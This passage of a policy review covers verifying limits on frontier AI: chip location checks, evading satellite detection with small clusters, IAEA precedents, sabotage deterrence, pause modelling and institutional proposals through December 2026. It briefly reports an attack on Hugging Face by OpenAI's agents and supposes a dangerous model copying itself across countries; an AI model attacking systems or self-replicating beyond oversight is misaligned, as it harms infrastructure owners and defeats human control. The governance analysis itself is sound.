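The location check is fairly simple. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years.

Meters inside chips will take much longer. Chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and replacing enough of the old chips would take another four years. If work began now, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, governments may have less power to require them. The review estimates that chip manufacturing could become too dispersed, and AI training too easy to spread across sites, sometime between 2032 and 2036. A treaty signed in the next few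 years would have to rely mainly on visits, satellites and informants.

The hardware does not have to be unbreakable. A government laboratory can open a chip and alter its circuits, but it could hardly do this to thousands of chips, and inspectors might notice the damage. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing is more serious because it would affect every chip of that type.

### Small sites, secret research and stolen models

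Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors' ability to find hidden sites will be the first thing to fail as the limit on compute falls. They cite a test in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one that used more than 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one in the sample. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, which need large and distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container.

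A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest proposed limit, in about three days. That limit is therefore far too low for satellites to enforce.

Sales records are more useful. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Investigators could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government actively hid it, though a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

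Research is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers had produced about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers working in secret would eventually want a bigger cluster. Inspectors could also check declared training runs for methods that nobody had published before the ban. These checks would not catch a government with a large secret data centre.

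Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban on research and considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. One model is the US financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Short-notice inspections have a less encouraging precedent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand one at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever done so.

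Informants will be less useful if AI systems take over most AI research, because a secret project will then employ fewer people who could report it.

None of these methods can find stolen or copied models. Shavit's scheme can show that a developer trained a forbidden model, but perhaps only after somebody has copied it. Daley wants chips to report during training, because finding the run afterwards gives no warning.

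### The IAEA in Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited the nuclear sites it had declared and reported no violation. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at the Tuwaitha research centre, in buildings that earlier inspectors had no right to enter on their regular visits. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them test for traces of nuclear material. Countries can choose whether to sign it.

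The inspectors did better in 2003. On 7 March the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later and found no such programme either.

IAEA inspectors caught North Korea's violation early. In 1992 they compared the country's declaration with samples from its plutonium plant and concluded that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. They asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused, and the IAEA reported the country to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 to 2002. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

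An AI inspectorate could fail in two ways. It might inspect only the sites a government declares, as the IAEA did in Iraq before 1991, or it might find a violation but other governments might not agree on how to stop it. In North Korea's case, governments had 13 years between the IAEA's report of a violation and the country's first nuclear test. They would have much less time to stop an AI training run, which takes months.

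### Why AI is harder to inspect than uranium

Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can wipe off a wall years later, and border guards can detect its radiation. Chips emit no such signal when they cross a border, and the only traces of a training run are the records stored on the chips and those kept by their owner. Stealing a model doesn't require removing anything, as stealing uranium does, because a thief can copy it. Chips also have far more legitimate uses than highly enriched uranium.

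Inspections can also expose secrets, the problem that Shulman hoped to solve with an AI inspector. Daley points out that to check a training run, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. These details could reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power for a war and which data centres its military relies on. Better AI makes the problem worse, because a rival could store reports that look harmless and later use the AI to extract secrets from them.

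Governments will therefore restrict what inspectors see. Uncertainty about compliance then grows, and opponents of the treaty demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley wants the inspected country to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept, but he says this has not yet been proven to work against a hostile state.

He also considers a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Both could keep developing AI, but neither would be taken by surprise. This would appeal to governments that expect the lead to keep changing hands, but a government that expects to win a permanent advantage has little reason to warn its rival.

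### Penalties, air strikes and sabotage

An inspectorate can report a violation, but governments have to respond. Daley suggests starting with extra inspections and then suspending access to markets. Governments could also stop the sale of chips to the violator, though this would have little effect on China. One design would let suppliers slow down chips they had already delivered. If a supplier refused to renew a chip's licence, the chip would run at 1% of its normal performance. Importing countries are unlikely to accept this if the United States alone controls the licences.

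Broader economic sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006 but has continued to build nuclear weapons.

In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine that such measures were not enough. He said other states should be willing to destroy a forbidden cluster of chips by airstrike, even if the country building it had never signed the agreement. He accepted some risk of nuclear war because he expected a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. His conclusion is hard to avoid for someone who shares that expectation, but a government that puts the risk at 5% would probably not start a war over a data centre.

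The threat to bomb a data centre is most believable against countries without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but Iraq responded by expanding its secret nuclear programme, which the IAEA then failed to find. Few people would believe the threat if it were made against the United States or China, the countries most likely to build a superintelligence, because either could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

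*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter each other by threatening sabotage, which would not need a treaty. If one state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would disrupt the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and move to physical attacks on data centres if those failed. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends that governments make clear what would provoke an attack, and build data centres far from cities.

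A covert cyberattack is a more credible threat than an air strike, since the attacker can deny it and the damage may be small. But it is a weaker deterrent. A country can launch its nuclear missiles after an attack and still inflict terrible damage, whereas a saboteur has to succeed before the rival's project does. Developers regularly save their progress, so a damaged training run can often resume from the last saved version. The threat also gives governments a reason to hide their data centres, because attackers could use a list made for inspectors to choose targets.

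### How long a pause could last

Each side in a pause can also respond to cheating by resuming development itself. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled how long that threat would keep an agreement in place. In the model, two countries, one six months ahead of the other, stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumed on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, because most of its earlier progress came from copying the leader and it would have less left to copy as the gap closed.

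Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later can work faster. The follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up after a 12-month pause, and 5.7 months after a 24-month pause, even though the visible gap between the two countries would not have changed.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and the race resumes. Call the chance of getting caught q. Cheating does not pay if

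3.2 − 2.2q ≤ 2.5

so q must be at least 32%. The less time there is to catch a cheat, the more intensive the monitoring has to be. Gan assumes that each country would pay for monitoring only up to 1.5, its gain from cooperating. With his assumed costs, that buys enough monitoring only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months. Catch-up time falls below this in month 18.9 of the pause.

The table shows what happens if a single assumption changes and the others stay as they were.

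| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Resuming development takes a month to organise | Month 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot begin |

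Verified safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. Cheaper monitoring provides the largest extension. After month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, a side that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before development was due to restart.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the months are not forecasts. His standard for deterrence is also low. A 32% chance of getting caught makes cheating unprofitable on average, but 68% of attempts would still go undetected. If a government insisted on a 90% chance of catching cheating, monitoring would cost about 5.2 even at the start, more than three times what cooperation is worth to it.

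The threat to resume development is also not always credible. Gan repeated the calculation with the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario. For the first six months, resuming the race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let its rival cheat. Under these assumptions, cooperation could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, whereas the AI Futures Project's own plan calls for a five-year pause.

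In the model, the time needed to catch up shrinks because computing power keeps growing. It would stop shrinking if countries also stopped adding chips. This result supports the limits on chip production in both the pause-button paper and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but those limits would also affect hospitals, universities and everyone else who uses AI chips.

### The case for denying chips instead

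Some American strategists reject the whole approach. Dodge and Hochberg argued in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (July 2026) that China would sign an agreement in order to break it. They expected American courts to make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would let its own companies cheat. Because China is behind in advanced models and chips, they argued, it would gain by slowing everyone else down. They cited German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

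They also think that there is nothing to inspect because, unlike a missile, which an inspector can count, the same AI model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. They would instead deny China and its allies chips, software and talent, and develop AI as fast as possible. They expect the American advantage in chips and related technology to last another five to ten years.

Their example shows that inspectors cannot easily control how people use a finished model, but not that they cannot check a large training run, which needs thousands of chips for weeks. Denying chips also requires much of the information an inspectorate would need, including who owns each chip and who is renting it. Dodge and Hochberg themselves complain that smuggling and cloud services have made the present controls leaky. If the race models are right, developing AI as fast as possible also makes a disaster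 more likely, whoever wins.

Their doubts about China have support in the White House. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said in September that China had already rejected a slowdown, and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). That is a reason not to sign a cap today, but also a reason to fund better verification, unless the government has decided it would never want an agreement.

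### What American and Chinese experts proposed in September 2026

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts, looked for measures that need less trust. They published their recommendations shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. They worried that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a cyberattack on its own, leaving the other government minutes to decide whether it was under attack.

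The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes the main proposals:

- Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure.
- Jiang wants to forbid AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and to protect energy, finance and healthcare.
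- Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for incidents involving AI.

The proposals build on a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had officially endorsed the proposals when they appeared.

These measures restrict how armed forces use AI and would not slow the development of AGI. Some would be as hard to verify as a limit on training, since an outsider cannot easily tell whether a human approved a cyberattack. But a hotline requires no inspectors, and neither country would have to give up a lead to install one. It could also make sabotage less dangerous. If a data centre or power station failed during a race, the two governments could use the hotline to find out whether it was an attack before responding.

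## How the parts were meant to grow into a global regime

A global regime has to bind every state able to build frontier AI, and few authors expected to get there in one step. Most hoped that a smaller arrangement would spread. Other countries might copy a national law, a club of allies might attract new members, or the United States and China might extend an agreement between them to everyone else. Governments might also add stricter protocols to a general treaty, or a disaster might make them act.

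### Laws that other countries copy

A law can spread because companies prefer to build one product for every market, or because officials save work by copying an existing text. The EU's data protection law of 2016 spread in both ways. Microsoft extended the main European privacy rights to its customers worldwide, and Brazil passed a similar law in 2018.

Belfield saw the start of something similar in AI, since the US reporting order, the EU's AI Act and a draft law by Chinese scholars all used training compute to decide which models needed extra scrutiny. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Demis Hassabis offered another possible approach in July 2026. He wants a US-led standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, which the industry funds and a federal agency supervises.

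Several countries could also jointly set conditions for access to their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an essay by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want EU members and countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit only AI companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits.

This route gives a government power over what a company sells in its market, but not over a model that the company trains abroad and uses only internally. A country with leading developers can also withdraw its rules, as the United States did with its reporting order after less than 15 months.

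### A club that others pay to join

A few allies can agree on rules quickly and reserve some trade or technology for countries that follow them. Other countries then accept the rules to gain access. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, grew this way. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration (Trager 2026, *Foreign Affairs*). It has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

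But *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that a club makes decisions easier but may make it harder to enlist other countries later. Belfield expected his International AI Agency to begin without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls and American fears of spying. China joined the Financial Action Task Force 18 years after its creation. A similar delay would matter more for AI, since China is one of the two countries most likely to build AGI.

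### An American and Chinese agreement extended to the rest

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). An agreement between them would cover most frontier development immediately, and together they could press other countries to accept it.

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, then opened it to all countries. More than 100 eventually joined, but France and China refused and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

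With AI, the process could stop before the two leading countries agree, because neither the U.S. nor China trusts the other to slow down too. Lee's *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* cites a Stanford estimate that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026.

Lee, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, still sees a chance for the US and China to cooperate, because China's government fears AI that could hack state institutions or cause disorder. That fear gives it a reason to control AI at home, but not necessarily to let Americans verify those controls. Existing talks between the two governments cover financial stability and the misuse of AI by criminals and other hostile groups. The Korea Times article proposes adding loss of control over AI and self-improving AI to the agenda.

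### A general treaty with stricter protocols later

In a framework convention, governments first agree on aims and set up regular meetings, then negotiate binding limits in separate protocols. The first treaty requires little of them, so many can join before they agree on anything difficult.

The ozone treaties moved from general aims to limits on chemicals in two years. The 1992 climate convention took five years to produce the Kyoto Protocol, which took another eight to come into force. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew from it. Annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1992.

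Regulating frontier AI would require only a few companies to change what they do, as in the ozone case. But governments expect to lose a great deal through restraint, and no harmless substitute for AGI is ready, so the problem also resembles climate change. A framework convention on AI might therefore never get beyond meetings and general aims.

### A crisis that makes governments act

A disaster can make governments accept measures they rejected the year before. The Moderate Voice's *AI builders say slow down. The president says go faster* points to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, after which the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, governments adopted two conventions on reporting such accidents and helping the countries affected. Trager adds that the Financial Action Task Force issued rules against terrorist financing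 within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force already existed when governments needed them, which suggests that crises are most useful for strengthening existing institutions. Governments may also disagree about what a crisis means. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that evidence of AI risk that convinces some people has no effect on others. They also warn that governments might respond with a shallow fix, or that the first clear warning might come from a system nobody can stop.

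The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a mild test of this route. It led to speeches at the United Nations and contributed to new promises by companies, but by December it had not produced a binding international limit.

### Four institutions from 2023

Some authors designed several institutions that would support one another. Ho and colleagues proposed four in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*:

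- A **Commission on Frontier AI** would establish what experts agree on about risks and benefits.
- An **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would turn that knowledge into standards, help countries to apply them and perhaps check that they did.
- An **AI Safety Project** would give leading researchers the computing power and model access to find better safety methods.
- The **Frontier AI Collaborative** would share AI and could reward countries that followed the standards.

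A failure in one of these bodies would weaken the others. If the Commission's experts could not agree, governments would have less reason to accept common standards. Agreement might be difficult because there was far less research on AI than on climate science, where 234 scientists used 14,000 papers for one recent assessment. The Safety Project would need access to models that companies might not want to share, and it could take safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

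The package also gives the leading countries little reason to join. A poor country might accept safety standards in return for access to AI, but the United States and China already have that access. Ho and colleagues thought that shared concern about the risks might persuade states to take part, but left open how to bring in the most important ones.

### Belfield's sequence

Belfield's plan has a clearer order. National regulators would first require risk assessments before large training runs, then stronger security, reports from data centres and approval before release. Government safety institutes would compare their test methods, and the best ones would become common standards through regular summits. The International AI Agency would grow out of this cooperation, and the Secure Chips Agreement would back up its checks.

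The last part is a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier models. It would start with a pilot, and members would decide separately on each larger computing cluster, as CERN's members do with each new accelerator. Governments would steer the newest chips, perhaps eventually all of them, to the project rather than ban private frontier training. The project could then reassure rivals by sharing some information about its training runs.

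The order follows nuclear history. The IAEA began in 1957 with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed about a decade later, and the IAEA's model agreement for wider inspections came only in the early 1970s.

Each part of the plan makes the next one more useful. The agency could not penalise a country that ignored it unless the chip agreement was in place, and suppliers would have no agreed way to decide who should get chips without the agency. If each of the four parts had an independent 70% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 24% of the time. The parts would still have some value on their own, since a national regulator can make companies safer even if the joint project never starts.

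Belfield assumed that frontier training would continue to need enormous amounts of compute, and accepted that the case for his plan would be much weaker if it didn't. The United States has since dropped its reporting order and relaxed some of its chip controls.

### The case for building an off switch first

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared four directions that the world might take:

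- **Off switch and halt:** countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, then probably use them.
- **US national project:** the US government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide.
- **Light touch:** governments leave most decisions to companies.
- **Threat of sabotage:** states keep AI weak by threatening to disrupt one another's projects.

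The table gives their ratings of the danger in each case. "Lock-in" means that a harmful system of government or set of values becomes permanent.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

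These ratings are judgements, and they assume that the off switch works. Someone who expects researchers to solve the control problem soon would rate the first column differently.

MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of the paper describes the light-touch direction as close to the present situation. It argues that if a halt is not yet politically possible, governments should begin with the off switch. This would include ways to find and monitor large concentrations of chips, legal powers to shut projects down, and a clear chain of command.

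A switch for halting AI development, and the monitoring it requires, could take years to build, so a government that waited for proof of danger might then be unable to act. Like the case for "building the brakes", the case for building the switch early might appeal to governments that see no need for a halt yet. They could also use the same monitoring against terrorists. The switch could have several levels, from stopping one kind of training for a few months to a worldwide moratorium lasting decades.

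A simple version might cover only the United States. Barnett and Scher suggest that the US could stop first and use its lead to negotiate, which would show other countries that it took the danger seriously. If its lead were small, the US would have to stop at the same time as China. The 2.7% gap that Lee cites suggests that the two would need to stop together, although China has far less computing power.

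A government that opposes a halt also has reason to oppose building the switch. Once the switch existed, other countries and the public would press for its use, and whoever controlled it could cripple a rival's industry. Barnett and Scher think a switch built and run by many countries is less likely to lead to tyranny than a halt imposed by one dominant power. They concede that the switch would be difficult to build and that a halt is not a complete strategy, since people would still have to decide when to end it.

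### What the packages leave out

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a literature review, sorted proposals for new international bodies into seven models. The table uses these models to compare the packages proposed by Ho and colleagues and by Belfield with what existed in December 2026.

| Function | Ho and colleagues | Belfield | In place internationally |
|---|---|---|---|
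| Scientific consensus | Commission on Frontier AI | Reports for AI summits | UN scientific panel |
| Political consensus and norms | Governance Organization | AI summits | UN dialogue and summit declarations |
| Coordinated regulation | Governance Organization | International AI Agency | Council of Europe convention, in part |
| Enforcement | Perhaps the Governance Organization | Agency inspections and chip controls | None for frontier AI |
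| Emergency response | None | None | None |
| Joint research | AI Safety Project | Allied project | Some cooperation between national safety institutes |
| Sharing benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Agency and allied project | No scheme tied to restraint |

Neither package includes a body to handle an emergency, such as a dangerous model that has copied itself to computers in several countries. An inspectorate can find a forbidden training run, but in an emergency someone else must be able to reach data centre operators in many countries within hours. The off switch is the only one of the three proposals designed for this, and it still leaves its institutional design as an open question.

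### Whether to begin with weak steps

The Korea Times article recommends starting with voluntary promises between companies and independent evaluation, then moving to binding rules and an international enforcement body. Small steps let officials learn how to inspect a data centre, and let rivals see whether the others keep minor promises before risking a major one. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) thought it too soon to tell which would be most feasible out of an agreement to stop the technology from spreading, an agreement that relied on inspections, and an international monopoly. But they identified some early steps that would be useful for all three, so they argued that the choice could wait.

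Critics reply that there may not be enough time. The IAEA took about 13 years from its founding to reach its model inspection agreement. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would reach the same stage in 2040. Barnett and Scher expect AI smarter than the smartest humans in the 2020s or 2030s. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that export controls and pre-release tests are far too weak for the danger, and that governments should urgently negotiate a ban instead.

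A weak first step can also make a bad design hard to change. The 1992 climate convention listed the countries it counted as developed, and the Kyoto Protocol limited emissions only for such countries. China had no limit, although it became the largest emitter within about a decade of the protocol's signing. An AI treaty could create the same problem if it exempted countries that have no frontier developers today. A temporary first agreement, like Intelsat's, would reduce this risk.

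The two sides disagree more about promises than about practical work. Barnett and Scher also want governments to build technical and legal capacity before they agree on a halt. A chip registry or trained inspectors would be useful under almost any later treaty. A declaration of principles gives later agreements much less to build on, and governments can use it to claim progress while development continues.

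### One central body or several

When OpenAI proposed its inspectorate in 2023, many people were looking for a single institution to govern advanced AI. Less than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that this search "has faded" because AI creates too many different problems and involves too many kinds of organisation.

Even the nuclear system has several parts. The IAEA inspects, the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the main promises, and a group of suppliers coordinates export controls. An arrangement like this can start in pieces and survive the failure of one of them. China could join a scientific panel, for example, without joining an American chip club. But overlapping bodies let governments choose the one with the weakest rules, and each body can assume that another is dealing with a problem.

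Several bodies can study risks, write standards or share benefits at once without much harm. But in a halt, data centre operators in many countries would need the same order at the same time, so governments would have to decide beforehand who could give it.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The most formal agreement so far is a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Countries that ratify it must ensure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the treaty excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and it does not restrict the training of frontier models.

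In September 2025 more than 200 public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, with strong enforcement. The call had no binding force, and by early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any such limits.

The UN's scientific panel and its annual dialogue between governments, both created in August 2025, have no power over developers either. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence but don't tell governments what to do, and they cover only civilian AI. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the panel published its first brief, on safety and loss of human control, on 21 September 2026. The panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026).

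On the same day, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before release and for sharing reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI crossed capability thresholds. That last role is the closest any of these initiatives comes to proposing an emergency body.

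Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and sets no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The call also does not ask for a slowdown, according to Enikos' *AI*. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he would prefer a UN agency like the IAEA, but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the institution just for belonging to the UN.

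The next day, António Guterres asked the General Assembly for "responsible pacing" of AI, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better reporting of incidents. Aguirre wanted much more, including a requirement that developers get a licence before starting work and a halt to work on AI that improves itself.

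On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested that governments consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards and an institution to set technical standards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He called for testing before release and clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, but said it was "too late to call for a halt". A later protocol could restrict training, though Singapore did not propose one.

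### Trager's standards body

Trager, who led the 2023 work on certifying countries, returned to the idea on 3 December 2026. For now, he sees little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI. He suggests that governments could instead create a standards body through a summit declaration, as the G7 did with the Financial Action Task Force, and have it working within months. As in the 2023 scheme, members would enforce its standards through their own laws and trade.

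Trager's suggested standards would restrict some frontier development. They could prohibit models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow AI to improve itself only under strict supervision and with a reliable way to stop it. To check compliance, the body could read each country's published laws and get data from cloud providers and developers.

An essay in Fortune (2026) had already argued in May that finance was a better model than nuclear arms control, because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure. The comparison is weaker for penalties. Banks obey the Financial Action Task Force's standards partly because they fear losing access to dollars. The United States therefore helps enforce those standards, but it might be the country that fails to meet standards for AI.

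Trager points out that other countries also control essential supplies. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and Germany makes the optics. South Korea makes memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan make important materials. Together they could pressure even American companies, but several of these countries depend on the United States for defence. Trager thinks the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. No government had set up such a body when he wrote, and Trump had rejected international governance of AI ten weeks earlier.
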